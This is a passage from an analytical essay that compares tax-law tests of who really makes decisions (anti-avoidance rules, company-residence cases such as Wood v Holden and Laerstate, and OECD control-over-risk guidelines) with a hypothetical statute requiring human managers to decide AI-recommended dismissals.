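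The effects of anti-avoidance rules are also hard to measure because countries do not adopt them at random times. *Technological Changes and Countries' Tax Policy Design* (Brühne, Jacob and Schütt, 2025) studied 34 OECD countries from 1996 to 2016 and found that those more exposed to technological change in the United States tended to have tighter rules. New technology can also change companies' profits and where they report them, so it may cause both a reform and part of the change in tax rates that follows. Comparison groups reduce this problem but may not remove it.

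Tax researchers at least have a number that companies must publish. A regulator enforcing a limit on AI decision-making would have no measure as good, because it couldn't tell who really decided from how often managers reject the AI's recommendations.

### Do GAARs deter abuse or lawful planning?

An early version of the Cowx and Kerr study offered two explanations for the change in the average company. The company may have stopped doing things that a GAAR forbids, or its planning may have been mostly acceptable and it cut back because the new rule made it nervous. The draft gave the second explanation as more likely because earlier research suggested that the average company does not avoid tax aggressively.

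If that is right, a GAAR works partly by deterring people it was not meant to catch. The later finding that below-median avoiders did not change their behaviour counts against this explanation, since that group should include nervous companies too. But if the return to normal tax rates explains the gap between the groups, the average company may have cut back. And even if only above-median avoiders cut back, they are half of all companies, so much of what they gave up would have been lawful planning.

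In the 2020 draft, companies' effective tax rates also became steadier after a GAAR, which Cowx and Kerr interpret as lower tax risk. Companies may have dropped schemes that might fail in an audit, or they may have stopped claiming legitimate benefits whose treatment was uncertain. The result disappeared in some alternative versions of the test. In a 2013 poll by the accounting firm EY, 30% of webcast participants said they did not consider GAARs when managing tax risk, so some companies may not have been worried about the rules at all. A direct test of which explanation is right would need records of the arrangements that companies abandoned, which are mostly in their advisers' files.

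Kudła (2017), in *General anti-avoidance rule*, explains why a GAAR might deter lawful planning more than abuse. Risk-averse taxpayers give up arrangements that a court would probably have allowed, while risk-neutral ones, which he thinks include many large companies, carry on with arrangements that a court would reject. A GAAR without a penalty makes this worse, because a company that loses pays only the tax it would have owed anyway. By the same reasoning, a vague limit on AI decisions might lead a cautious firm to stop giving its managers useful software, while a bolder firm keeps its 40-second confirmations.

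There is some evidence that GAARs harm ordinary business. In a 2026 draft, *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, Cowx and Kerr examined 12 cases in which an OECD or G20 country adopted or changed a GAAR. Growth in foreign investment from each partner country fell by 9.7 to 11.6 percentage points compared with countries that had not yet made the change. Investment that would have grown by 12% in a year would instead have grown by 0.4% to 2.3%. The fall was concentrated in countries with low tax rates. It also appeared in a measure that excludes money merely passing through shell companies, so it seems to have affected real businesses.

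A country that loses a factory loses something of value, whatever the investor's tax plans were. But the result does not show that the planning was lawful, because some investors may have chosen the country only for a scheme that the GAAR then blocked. The result also conflicts with older studies. Kudła cites research in which German companies had more subsidiaries in countries with a GAAR, although he suspects this is because countries attractive to investors are more likely to adopt one.

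Companies may also respond by breaking the law. *Are General Anti-Tax Avoidance Rules Related to Corporate Bribery?* (2026), a conference paper covering 18,800 Chinese company-years from 2012 to 2018, found more bribery after China strengthened its GAAR, partly because effective tax rates changed. One study of one country is thin evidence, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that can no longer get a result openly has more reason to seek it secretly.

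### Government wins and losses

Governments win a substantial share of GAAR cases, though the counts are rough. *GAAR in 2024 and Beyond* (MacDonald, 2024) reports that almost 500 Canadian decisions had considered the GAAR by early 2024, and that the government won about half. The government did slightly better in the Supreme Court of Canada, winning more than half of six cases. The total of almost 500 seems to come from a keyword search, so it may include decisions that dealt with the GAAR only in passing and count one dispute several times as it moved through the courts.

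Kudła reports a 2012 study of Australian cases by Whait, Whittenburg and Horowitz, in which the tax authority won two-thirds of the cases. Their statistical model suggests that taxpayers would have won three-quarters if the courts had not found features such as a dominant tax purpose or a mismatch between the timing of the scheme and its benefits. The statute tells judges to consider these features, among other matters, so the result is mildly reassuring about how they apply it.

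No reliable count appears to exist for the American economic substance doctrine, and one would be difficult to make because judges often reject a tax shelter on several grounds at once.

A win rate is a poor measure of how well a rule works, because the parties usually settle when the outcome is clear. For example, a government might have 100 disputes, 80 of them with taxpayers who plainly abused the law and give up before trial. If it wins ten of the other 20, it has succeeded in 90% of the disputes but only 50% of the trials. Conversely, a government that brought only its easiest cases could have an excellent record in court but deter very little avoidance.

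Judges may also be better at recognizing some kinds of avoidance than others. In *GAAR in Action*, Hwong and Li (2020) studied cases from Australia, Canada and New Zealand and found modest support for the legal scholar Tim Edgar's claim that courts struggle with "substitution" cases. In these cases, roughly, a taxpayer replaces one transaction with a close equivalent that is taxed less. Hwong and Li suggest that an economic substance test would improve Canada's rule, and Canada has since added a version of one. Variant C of the dismissal example has a similar structure, since the firm replaces its own software with a vendor's score that does the same job.

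When Britain's general anti-abuse rule began in 2013, the Trades Union Congress estimated that it would recover £40 million to £60 million a year, or about 0.2% of the £25 billion lost to avoidance (cited in Kudła). But the Congress was a critic of the rule, and its forecast could not include schemes that nobody would try to sell once the rule existed.

Poland's first GAAR did not last long enough to build a record. From 2003, officials could disregard the tax effects of a transaction if the taxpayer could expect no significant benefit from it other than lower tax. On 11 May 2004 the Constitutional Tribunal struck the rule down. It held that the wording was too vague for taxpayers to foresee how officials would apply it, and that the constitution requires clearer law where the state imposes a tax. Poland then had no GAAR until July 2016. The new version came with a council of outside experts.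 Kudła describes such councils as a common safeguard against overuse, but warns that they can slow cases down and may favour whichever side supplies most of the members. A broad limit on AI decisions could face the same constitutional objection in a country with similar principles, especially if it carried penalties.

### The American tax shelter wave

In the 1990s and early 2000s, American accounting firms, law firms and banks sold ready-made tax shelters to companies and rich individuals. One of the most popular was Son of BOSS, named after an earlier shelter called the Bond and Option Sales Strategy. In a typical version, an investor bought an option for, say, $10 million and sold a nearly matching one for $9.9 million, so the pair cost him $100,000. He put both into a partnership and claimed that his stake had cost $10 million. He left out his obligation under the option he had sold,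 arguing that it might never fall due. When he gave up the stake, he reported a loss of almost $10 million.

The government's early record in court against tax shelters was mixed. In 2001, appeals courts ruled for Compaq, which had bought and resold foreign shares within about an hour to claim a tax credit, and for UPS. By 2006 the government was winning more of the large cases, including those against Dow Chemical and Coltec. The Coltec decision alone saved the government from paying a refund of more than $80 million.

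Settlements brought in far more. In May 2004 the IRS offered Son of BOSS investors a deal that required them to give up all the losses they had claimed and, unless they had already disclosed the shelter, pay a penalty of 10% or 20%. In March 2005 it announced that it had collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 taxpayers, or about $2.7 million each. The total was about forty times the size of the Coltec judgment. There does not seem to be an official figure for what the government recovered in court from the whole wave of shelters.

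Most of these investors settled before any appeals court had ruled on Son of BOSS, so a string of court defeats cannot explain why they settled. They had reason to think the IRS would find them. From December 2001 to April 2002, it had waived certain penalties for taxpayers who disclosed questionable transactions, and more than 1,000 did. It also used legal summonses to get client lists from the firms that sold the shelters, and in 2004 Congress added penalties for failing to disclose shelters. A regulator enforcing a delegation limit might get similar information from software vendors, because a vendor knows which firms bought its dismissal scores and may know how quickly those firms' managers confirm them.

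Some sellers of tax shelters had gone beyond avoidance to evasion. In August 2005 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $456 million and admitted that its staff had helped clients evade at least $2.5 billion in tax, partly by concealing the shelters from the IRS.

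## Company residence: whether the directors who signed also decided

The rules on company residence are the closest thing in tax law to a test of AI authority because they depend on who made a company's decisions, whereas most anti-avoidance doctrines concern what a transaction amounted to or why somebody entered into it. Under British law, a company is resident in Britain if it was incorporated there or if its "central management and control" is there, as Tax Journal explains. A business that wants to keep a gain out of British tax can therefore set up a company abroad, appoint local directors and send them papers to sign. A court then has to determine whether those directors decided anything or only signed what somebody in Britain had already decided.

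### Where a company really does business

The Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020) recounts the two founding cases. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v Howe* (1906), a diamond company had its mines, head office and shareholders' meetings in South Africa. But most of its directors lived in England, and at their meetings in London they settled the contracts with diamond dealers, the development of the mines and the use of the profits. The House of Lords held that the company was resident in Britain. Lord Loreburn wrote that a company resides where it carries on its real business, and that this is "where the central management and control actually abides". He treated this as a question of fact, which a court answers by studying how the business runs rather than by reading the company's rules.

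*Unit Construction Co Ltd v Bullock* (1959) concerned three Kenyan subsidiaries of a British company, Alfred Booth & Co. The local boards "were standing aside" in everything important, and the parent's board ran the subsidiaries from London, though their constitutions gave it no authority to do so. The House of Lords still held that the subsidiaries were resident in Britain, because residence depends on where people actually manage a company, even if they ought to manage it elsewhere. Viscount Simonds worried that a company could otherwise avoid British residence by registering abroad and requiring its directors to meet there, while taking every important step from Britain.

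In the invented dismissal example, the equivalent would be managers who never open the queue while someone in head office clicks "confirm" in their names. A firm with good lawyers would avoid this, just as most tax planners make sure the foreign board meets.

### Advice, orders and ill-informed decisions

The leading case on a board that does meet is the Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually known as *Wood v Holden*. Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell a chain of greeting-card shops. In July 1996, a British Virgin Islands company owned by trusts they had set up sold just under half the business to a Dutch company, Eulalia, for £23.7 million. Three months later, Eulalia sold the shares to an outside buyer for about £30.8 million. The first sale produced no taxable gain if Eulalia was resident in the Netherlands, but the Woods owed about £12.3 million if it was resident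 in Britain.

Eulalia's only director was a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The Woods' advisers, Price Waterhouse, had planned the whole scheme and drafted the purchase agreement, including the price. The Special Commissioners, who heard the case first, found no evidence that ABN AMRO had considered whether the price was right. They held that signing was not enough, because the company needed to make an "effective decision", which required some minimum of information.

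The High Court disagreed, and so did the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Chadwick first distinguished boards that act from boards that somebody else bypasses, as in *Unit Construction*. When a board does act, an outsider may propose, advise and influence, and the decision is still the directors' unless the outsider dictates it. Price Waterhouse had certainly expected ABN AMRO to agree, but there was no evidence that it had given the bank orders, and Chadwick thought a major bank was unlikely to take orders from a client's advisers. Eulalia also had good reason to accept, since the seller was its own parent and lent it the whole price without interest.

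Chadwick then rejected the commissioners' requirement that directors have proper information. Ill-informed or ill-advised decisions "remain management decisions", he wrote, even if the directors would have chosen differently after looking into the matter more carefully. But he adopted the analysis of the High Court judge, Mr Justice Park, who accepted that directors who sign "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are" would probably not be managing the company.

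Sir Christopher Staughton added that ABN AMRO had been both entitled and able to turn the transaction down. Taken alone, that remark would help the firm in the dismissal example, whose managers can always refuse. But before the second sale, ABN AMRO had also engaged Price Waterhouse on Eulalia's behalf and received two written reports, and it normally had its own head of legal review the documents. As a large bank, it could afford to lose a client, which put it in a stronger position to refuse than a manager who reports to the people who bought the software.

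### Four grades of signature

Three years later, the First-tier Tribunal's *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009) set out a scale for directors who follow somebody else's wishes:

1. The directors sign an agreement that somebody has put in front of them, open at the signature page, without looking at it. They have made no decision.
2. They know what they are signing but do not consider whether to refuse. To test this objectively, the tribunal asked whether they had the "absolute minimum" of information that anybody would need to make the choice. For a sale of shares, that would include some knowledge of, or advice on, whether the price was sensible. Without it, they have made no decision.
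3. They consider whether to refuse and have that minimum, but know less than a reasonable director would want to know. They have made a decision, though an ill-informed one.
4. They have enough information for an informed decision, and they make one.

The case concerned Dieter Bock, a German businessman who became joint chief executive of the London company Lonrho. He owned and was a director of Laerstate, a Dutch company with a large stake in Lonrho. The other director, Ed Trapman, lived in the Netherlands. For the period when Bock was a director, the tribunal easily found that control was in Britain, because he had authority to run Laerstate and did much of it from there. His lawyers argued that only board resolutions and signatures counted as acts of control, and that these had taken place abroad. The tribunal refused to consider them apart from the negotiations that led to them.

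Bock resigned on 30 August 1996, which left Trapman as the only person who could sign. Trapman then gave Anglo American, a mining company, notice that Laerstate would use its option to sell it the Lonrho shares, and on 29 October he exercised the option for about £258 million. Both men said that Trapman had been free to choose, but the tribunal did not believe them. In a letter to Anglo American's chairman, Bock had called the shares "my shares" and recalled saying on the telephone that the notice was coming. Trapman could also have exercised the option on 9 October, but he waited another 20 days for the money, and neither man explained why. The tribunal also saw no change in how Laerstate ran after Bock resigned. It put Trapman in the second grade.

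The tribunal wrote that it would have found that Trapman decided if the two men had discussed the notice fully and Trapman had weighed the alternatives before doing what Bock wanted. They lost partly because they claimed more independence for Trapman than the documents supported.

The second grade is hard to square with *Wood v Holden*, where the Court of Appeal called it a legal error to require an "effective decision". The tribunal suggested that the Court of Appeal had been thinking of directors in the third grade. That explanation is a little strained, because the tribunal also seems to have treated the unexplained £23.7 million price as an example of too little information, and the Court of Appeal had found a decision in that case. The scale is useful for sorting the facts, but a First-tier Tribunal cannot bind other courts to it.

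### The Australian objection

The High Court of Australia took a stricter view of obedient boards in *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016). Four companies had traded Australian shares and claimed that their directors managed them from Switzerland or Samoa. Peter Borgas, the director in Switzerland, testified that he owned the companies' parent and made all the commercial judgements. The trial judge found his evidence untruthful and concluded that Vanda Gould, who lived near Sydney, owned the companies and made their decisions, and that Borgas's office had produced only "pieces of paper".

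The High Court upheld that judgment. Four of its judges wrote that the line in *Wood v Holden* between influence and control must depend on whether the local board really considers a recommendation and adopts it as good for the company, or "just mechanically implements directions". They would not follow *Wood v Holden* if it meant that a board could carry out directions without considering the company's interests. They asked why an outsider who makes all the decisions usurps the board if it never meets, but not if it meets only to act out "the pretence of making those decisions".

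Gould's companies were so close to a sham that the judges did not need to settle what happens when honest directors do as they are told. That question came up in England soon afterwards.

### Development Securities at three levels

In 2004 the property group Development Securities owned subsidiaries and buildings that were worth less than it had paid for them. It wanted to set the losses against other gains, and the accounting firm PwC devised a way to make the losses bigger. Three new Jersey companies would use the group's money to buy the assets for their original cost plus an allowance for inflation. On PwC's figures, one of them would pay about £27.4 million for subsidiaries worth about £17.6 million. British directors would then replace the Jersey ones, and the group would sell the assets at a loss calculated from the inflated price. It hoped to save around £8 million in tax. The tax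 authority initially relied on *Ramsay* but dropped that argument, so the case depended only on whether the Jersey companies were resident in Jersey when they bought the assets.

The Jersey directors took some care. Their first meeting ran from about eleven until four, with a break for lunch. They asked PwC about stamp duty, took legal advice on whether the companies could lawfully overpay, and spotted an inconsistency in the option papers.

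In 2017 the First-tier Tribunal nevertheless ruled that the parent had made the decisions in Britain. It found that the directors had checked whether the plan was lawful but had never discussed whether it was a good idea for their companies or the group. An administrator's handwritten notes mentioned an "instruction" from the parent. The typed minutes described the board as acting "after consideration", but the tribunal dismissed this wording as formulaic.

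The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in 2019. It reasoned that directors of a wholly owned company with no creditors or employees at risk should mainly serve the shareholder, so agreeing to the parent's plan did not suggest that they had given up their role. It also thought that the long first meeting and the question about stamp duty showed that the directors were applying their minds.

In December 2020 all three judges in the Court of Appeal restored the First-tier Tribunal's ruling, largely because the Upper Tribunal had misread it as saying that the directors breached their duties. The First-tier Tribunal had found as a fact that the directors acted on what they took to be an order.

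The judges disagreed about whether this reasoning was sound. Lord Justice David Richards thought the finding about an order led inevitably to the conclusion that the parent had decided. Lord Justice Nugee had "very considerable reservations". He thought the only question was whether the directors made the decision, and that an instruction explained why they made it but did not show that they had not made it. He accepted the result because the companies had not asked the court to uphold the Upper Tribunal's decision on other grounds. Lord Justice Newey, who wrote the main judgment, took no position on those doubts. This split fits Tax Journal's description of the ruling as a victory of limited scope for the tax authority.

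The case also exposes a gap in the *Laerstate* scale, since a director can evidently pass its information test and still not decide. To test whether a director had considered refusing, the *Laerstate* tribunal looked at what information the director had. The Jersey directors had plenty, including PwC's explanation of the scheme and its purpose, but on the First-tier Tribunal's findings they never used it to consider whether to go ahead.

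### Recent rulings

On 30 July 2026, the First-tier Tribunal found that Cogefin, a Bermudian investment company, had been resident in Britain from 1999 to 2017. Devereux Chambers, whose barristers acted for the tax authority, reports in *FTT Releases Decision on Corporate Residence* (2026) that the directors were lawyers in Bermuda who had handed every kind of decision to Mr Ciardi, an investment banker in Britain and a beneficiary of the trust that owned the company. His decisions ranged from multi-million-pound hedge fund investments to the payment of property taxes. The directors saw themselves as trustees and treated his messages as the owner's instructions.

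The tribunal reduced the penalties because neither the directors nor Ciardi had deliberately failed to tell the tax authority that the company owed tax. Directors can therefore stop deciding for 18 years without anyone meaning to deceive the authorities, and managers who slowly come to trust software could do the same. Proving that the directors had stopped deciding was laborious, and S&W's *Location, location, location* reports that the ruling followed a review of 20,148 pages of correspondence.

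A second recent case concerned tax treaties. When two countries both claim a taxpayer as resident, many treaties settle the question by its "place of effective management". In the Court of Appeal's *Geoffrey Richard Haworth & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), family trusts had temporarily appointed trustees in Mauritius as part of a plan to avoid capital gains tax. CMS's *UK Tax Disputes Digest Autumn 2025* (2025) reports that the court confirmed that the treaty test differs from central management and control. As the tribunal in *Laerstate* had explained, the British test is only whether control is in Britain, while the treaty test requires weighing what happens in both countries and choosing one.

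A court applying a delegation limit could ask only whether the manager decided, or it could ask whether she or the software contributed more. That comparison would be harder for a single dismissal, because the manager and the software may have relied on the same facts.

### The 40-second manager on the scale

Suppose the manager's screen shows only a name, the recommendation and a button. She knows that each click dismisses somebody, but she cannot see the reasons or open the employee's file. She clicks without considering whether to refuse. She is in the second grade on the *Laerstate* scale and has not decided anything.

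The tribunal counted advice on the price as part of the minimum information, and the firm's lawyers could reasonably reply that the recommendation is such advice, from a system with a good record. But the recommendation is also the proposal that the manager is supposed to judge, like the shareholder's wishes in the tax cases. If one message could serve as both the proposal and the advice on it, every director who received an instruction would have the minimum information, and almost no cases would fall in the second grade.

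Now suppose the screen briefly summarises the employee's record and gives the reasons for the score. The manager knows the team, and each time she asks herself whether the system is wrong. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 160 words in 40 seconds. This would probably put her in the third grade, so she decides each dismissal, including the 990 a month in which she and her colleagues agree with the system. Under *Wood v Holden*, it would not matter that she might have chosen differently after an hour with the file.

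The residence cases therefore set a low standard. They require people to consider a choice, but not to consider it well. A legislature that wanted careful decisions about dismissals would have to require them separately.

The ten refusals a month could also mislead a court. The Jersey directors would have refused an unlawful plan, but the First-tier Tribunal held that checking the law was not the same as deciding to go ahead. If the managers refuse only when a dismissal would be illegal, such as when the employee is on protected leave, their refusals show little about who decided the other 990. In Nugee's view, though, a manager who checks the law and then confirms because the firm expects it has still made the decision.

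### An outsider with a will and an address

In each of these cases where the board had not decided, the judges could name who had: the parent's board in London, Bock, Gould or Ciardi. These people wanted something, told the directors about it and could be found in a particular country. Naming the decision-maker mattered in *Wood v Holden*, where the Special Commissioners never said who had made Eulalia's decisions if ABN AMRO had not. The higher courts accepted that the burden of proof started with the Woods, but held that their evidence was enough to shift it to the tax authority, which had nothing to show that anybody in Britain was in control.

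An AI system may not want anything, and the location of its servers is irrelevant to a delegation limit, so the distinction between advising and dictating depends on the people around the software. A recommendation is advice if managers may freely reject it, but close to an order if the firm punishes those who do. In the second case, the executives dictate. The firm could not satisfy the invented statute by arguing that these humans decided, because the statute requires a human manager to decide every dismissal, and the executives chose a policy without considering any of the 990 people.

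A judge who applied the statute could avoid part of this problem. In a residence case, the court has to place a company's management somewhere, and Viscount Simonds objected in *Unit Construction* that if he ignored the London board, the company would have no central management. In a dismissal case, the court could find that the manager did not decide without finding that the software did. But evidence would be harder to find. Judges have usually concluded that a board did not decide after seeing signs that somebody else had, such as Bock's letter or the administrator's notes. Software leaves no letter about "my shares", so a regulator would have to rely on records of the managers' own reviews.

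## Control over risk: who had the skill and information to decide

In *Wood v Holden*, the Court of Appeal accepted that badly informed directors can still make a decision. Transfer pricing rules, which govern the prices that companies in the same group charge each other, are stricter. They let a company keep the profit from taking a risk only if its own people understood that risk and made the main decisions about it.

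### From the contract to the people who decide

A multinational group can save tax by choosing the prices its companies charge each other, because a higher price moves profit from the buyer's country to the seller's. Most countries therefore tax each company as if it had dealt with the others at arm's length, as unrelated companies would. Unrelated companies expect a higher return for taking more risk, so tax officials need to know which company in the group bears each risk. The group can appear to settle this by signing a contract that assigns the risks, and the profits that go with them, to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

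The transfer pricing guidelines of the OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly rich countries that drafts international tax standards, treat such a contract as only "the starting point". Independent companies hold each other to their contracts because their interests differ. Two companies with the same owner may have no reason to. Officials therefore follow six steps:

1. Identify each economically significant risk specifically.
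2. Find out which company bears it under the contract.
3. Find out which companies make the decisions about it, which gain or lose from it, and which could afford the losses.
4. Check whether the companies follow the contract, and whether the company that bears the risk also controls it and could afford the losses.
5. If it fails either part of that check, assign the risk to the company that passes both. If several do, choose whichever has the most control.
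6. Price the transaction on that basis.

To control a risk, a company must be able to decide whether to take it on, pass it on or decline it, and whether and how to respond to it. The company must also actually make those decisions. It does not have to be able to change the risk itself. No company in a group can set the world price of copper, for instance, but one of them can decide how much copper to mine.

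These guidelines bind taxpayers only where national law adopts them, as British law does.

### Competence, information and signatures

Under the guidelines, the people who make the decisions should have competence and experience in the area of the risk, and should understand how their choice will affect the business. They also need a proper analysis of what could go well or badly. They can pay somebody else to gather and analyse the information, but they must be able to say what they need, judge whether the provider's work is adequate, and replace the provider if it is not. They must also actually check the work.

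The guidelines do not count "a mere formalising of the outcome of decision-making" as control, whether that means signing, holding a meeting to approve what people elsewhere have already decided, or keeping the minutes of that meeting. Judges in the residence cases were also suspicious of formal approvals, but they required decision-makers to have much less information. A director in the third grade of the *Laerstate* scale, whose ill-informed decision still counts for residence, would probably not control the risk.

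Setting a general policy does not count as controlling a risk. A group's board may limit how much money its companies tie up in unsold goods, but the risk of being left with unsold goods from a particular supply deal still belongs to the company that is able to decide how much to produce and actually makes that decision.

In one of the OECD's examples, three companies belong to the same group. Company A owns an asset and rents it to customers. Company B decided that the asset was worth buying, specified its features and arranged for A to buy it. Company C finds the customers and negotiates with them. Nobody at A can judge whether to buy the asset, how to use it or when to sell it, or even assess the purchase as a financial investment. A is therefore entitled to no more than a risk-free return, roughly what it would earn on safe government bonds. If the asset is unexpectedly destroyed, the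 loss falls on the companies that controlled the investment.

Suppose the asset is a drilling rig that cost $100 million and earns $30 million a year after running costs. A's country taxes profits at 5%, while the countries of B and C tax them at 25%. If A keeps all the profit, the group pays $1.5 million in tax. With a risk-free rate of 3%, A keeps only $3 million and the other $27 million goes to B and C, so the group pays

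$$3 \times 5\% + 27 \times 25\% = 6.9 \text{ million dollars}$$

The OECD's example of an investor who hires a fund manager seems to support the opposite conclusion. The manager chooses the investments from day to day, but the investor still controls the risk of losing money. She decided how much risk to take, hired this manager, set his objectives and the limits of his authority, and chose how much money to give him. She also checks his results.

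Her choices look a lot like policy, but she takes on this particular risk by making them, while the board's limit on unsold goods applies to every deal the group makes. She controls the risk that her portfolio will lose value, but she does not decide whether to buy a certain share on a certain morning. Who controls the risk therefore depends on how specifically officials describe it, so they have to describe it first.

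### The dismissals under the OECD's test

If the legislature in the dismissal example copied this test, the managers would need to be competent to judge a dismissal, have the relevant information and use it. A manager who sees only a name, a recommendation and a button would fail, as she did on the *Laerstate* scale.

A manager who reads a short summary and asks herself each time whether the system is wrong would probably pass the test in the residence cases. She might fail the control-over-risk test, which requires her to be able to tell whether the system considered the right facts and to ask for others if it didn't. She has little chance to do either in 40 seconds per employee.

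The executive who bought the system might be better qualified. Perhaps he tested it on old cases, set its objectives and reviews its errors every month. Like the investor, he controls a risk, in his case that the firm's approach to dismissals turns out badly. But for any one employee, he has only set policy, which does not satisfy the statute. Legislators who would accept his kind of control could instead reserve for humans only the choice and supervision of the system, though that would be a far weaker limit.

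In variant C, the firm buys its score from a vendor. Under the OECD's test, a company can outsource work and still control the risk. In another of the OECD's examples, a company pays an inspector to check the quality of goods that a manufacturer makes for it. The company keeps control of the risk of a product recall because it tells the inspector what to look for, reads the reports and can end either contract. Similarly, the firm's managers could still be the ones who decide, provided they understand what the score measures and can check it against what they know. If the vendor keeps its method secret and nobody at the firm can evaluate the score, the firm is more like Company A, which could not evaluate the rig it owned.

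The guidelines also stress evidence from before the outcome was known, because an audit may come years later. A company cannot take on a risk once its outcome is known. For the same reason, a note the manager wrote before she confirmed a dismissal would be better evidence than an explanation the firm's lawyers drafted after the employee sued.

The OECD leaves a risk with the company named in the contract if that company controls the risk and could afford the losses, even if others also exercise control. A limit on delegating decisions to AI could work the same way, so that a manager who really considered a dismissal would have decided it, however much the software had contributed.

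### Proposals that head office adopts unchanged

Tax treaties contain a simpler test that does not require assessing a decision-maker's competence. Under most treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or factory. An agent can also create one, but older versions of the OECD Model Tax Convention, the template for many treaties, generally required the agent to have authority to conclude contracts in the company's name and to use it regularly. Companies could avoid the rule by having the agent negotiate everything locally and send the contract abroad for signature.

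Since 2017, Article 5(5) of the OECD Model Tax Convention has also covered a person who habitually plays the principal role leading to contracts "routinely concluded without material modification" by the company. The OECD's commentary describes salespeople who persuade large customers to buy from a foreign parent company. The salespeople explain the parent's standard terms, and the customers then sign up on its website. The salespeople play the principal role even though they cannot change the terms and do not sign the contracts.

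In effect, the article tests how often a company adopts somebody else's proposal unchanged. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 draft contracts to a head office abroad in a year, and head office signs 990 unchanged. The article gives no percentage, but the company would struggle to deny that this was routine. The company would have a much better case if head office had renegotiated the price in 400 of them.

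A similar rule for dismissals would easily cover variant A, in which the firm renames the system's output a "recommendation", because the treaty rule was written for agents who formally only recommend. The dismissal rule would also be easy to enforce, since an inspector could start with the firm's log of confirmations.

Such a rule, however, would catch careful managers as well as careless ones. This is acceptable in the treaty rule, which only allows the agent's country to tax the profits connected with the agent's work, without implying that head office failed to decide. Under the invented statute, the same finding would make 990 dismissals unlawful. Head office can also change a price or a delivery date, while a manager can usually only confirm or refuse a dismissal, so her agreement provides less evidence of whether she thought about it.

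The result in variant C depends largely on how the firm uses the score. If it dismisses everyone below a cut-off that the vendor suggested, it has adopted the vendor's proposal unchanged. If managers combine the score with their own knowledge of the team and often end up with a different list, they have materially modified the proposal.

Legislators would have no reason to copy the Model's exemption for independent agents who act for a company in the ordinary course of their own business. The exemption makes sense in a treaty about where a company does business. A vendor with 500 customers looks independent and might invoke it, but an employee's dismissal is no less automated if the vendor has many other customers.

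### Inferring rights from conduct

*The Functional Fallacy* (Collier and Dykes, 2025) criticises the OECD's reliance on conduct, arguing that watching what companies do often does not reveal what rights they have. A company can sell goods as a principal, which takes the profits and losses, or as an agent, which earns a fee, and its salespeople might do the same work in both cases. Conduct also reveals little about the length of a contract or the notice needed to end it, though both affect the price. The paper cites an English case in which the clothing manufacturer William Baird had supplied Marks & Spencer for years without a contract covering the relationship. When Marks & Spencer dropped Baird, the court would not infer an enforceable agreement, partly because the companies' behaviour did not establish matters such as prices and volumes.

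They also complain that tax authorities skip a step. An authority that rejects a contract is supposed to work out the terms of the real transaction before it sets a price. In their experience, authorities often just find senior decision-makers in their own country and attribute a share of the profits to those people.

Swedish courts have sometimes allowed this. In the *Meda* case, a Luxembourg subsidiary with two to five employees had bought intellectual property from outside companies. The Swedish tax authority allowed the subsidiary a risk-free return and attributed 60% of the remaining profit to the subsidiary's Swedish parent, because the most important decision-maker worked there. In April 2024, an appeal court in Stockholm accepted this split without requiring the authority to show what contract independent companies would have signed.

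Tax authorities sometimes lose these cases. In 2022 the same authority lost *Pandox*, a case about a hotel group, because it had not done enough to show that the subsidiaries that owned the hotels lacked control. The Malaysian tax authority lost a case in 2023 because it had rejected a company's structure without specifying what the company would have done instead.

Collier and Dykes believe this uncertainty largely explains a rise in transfer pricing disputes. They are experienced practitioners, but they give no count of disputes. Dykes is a partner at PwC, which advises companies on transfer pricing, and Collier is a former partner there. Their legal argument does not depend on whether disputes have risen.

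The best reply is that related companies can write contracts with each other very easily. As early as 1979, the OECD observed in a report that groups could easily change or end such contracts, sometimes even retroactively. If officials had to accept these contracts, a group could put its profits almost anywhere by redrafting them. Collier and Dykes concede that relying on documents alone "would obviously be open to abuse". They also accept that conduct can reliably show some things, such as whether a company provided a service it had promised. Their most immediate suggestion is that authorities should state the core terms they infer. This would meet much of their objection and still let officials look beyond the contract.

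The objection about rights is weaker against a delegation limit, because a judge who finds that the manager did not decide does not need to write a substitute contract or divide up a profit. Checking whether the manager considered a dismissal is closer to checking whether a company provided a service. The reply applies fully, because a firm can write "the manager decides" into a job description as easily as a group can write an internal contract. But the complaint about skipped steps is a fair warning to regulators. A regulator should identify the decision that the manager failed to make and the information or skill that she lacked, not just say that the firm's process "looks automated".

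### When software makes the decisions

All of these tests assume that there is a decision-maker. Collier and van Elzelingen (2026), in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules*, consider multinationals that use AI to optimise their business decisions. The tax rules do not expressly require a human to make the important decisions, but they implicitly assume that each decision belongs to an identifiable decision-maker whose activities have a location. In their view, AI shows how far the rules depend on that assumption. Their research centre at Oxford also included the effect of delegating decisions to AI in the programme of its June 2026 conference, *Revisiting the Old, Facing the New* (2026).

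The earlier paper *Taxation of Autonomous AI* (2025) points out that traditional rules can deal with a robot fairly easily because it is in one physical place. It is harder to say which country should tax the income of an AI system that its owners, programmers and users do not fully control. Even ordinary multinationals tend to have clearer locations for officials to assign income to.

The treaty test of effective management also depends on finding the people at the top. In 2017, the OECD dropped this test for companies and told the two countries' tax authorities to negotiate instead. Traut and Weiss de Resende studied close to 300 treaties and protocols concluded since then for the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Oxford Business Tax Blog*. They found that negotiation has become the dominant approach, but a significant number of the treaties keep the old test. Under those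 treaties, a company that left its most important decisions to software could be hard to assign to either country.

The OECD's transfer pricing guidelines describe a case as exceptional if no company in the group both controls a risk and could afford the losses. Under the guidelines, officials should then find out how the case arose and adjust the transaction to a result that independent companies might have reached. A group might, however, run its purchasing, pricing and investment through one AI system, with staff in each country confirming proposals they cannot evaluate. On a strict reading, none of the group's companies would control those risks, and the exceptional case would become the normal one. Officials could instead look for whoever chose the system and set its objectives, as they would with the investor and her fund manager, but the group could answer that those people had only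 set policy.

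## How existing law tells a human decision from an automated one

Legislators and courts in Europe and the United States already distinguish human decisions from automated ones without borrowing from tax law. Some of their tests depend on what an organisation calls its software or whom it names as the decision-maker. Others depend on what a person did before approving the output, and a third group depends on how far the output determined the result.

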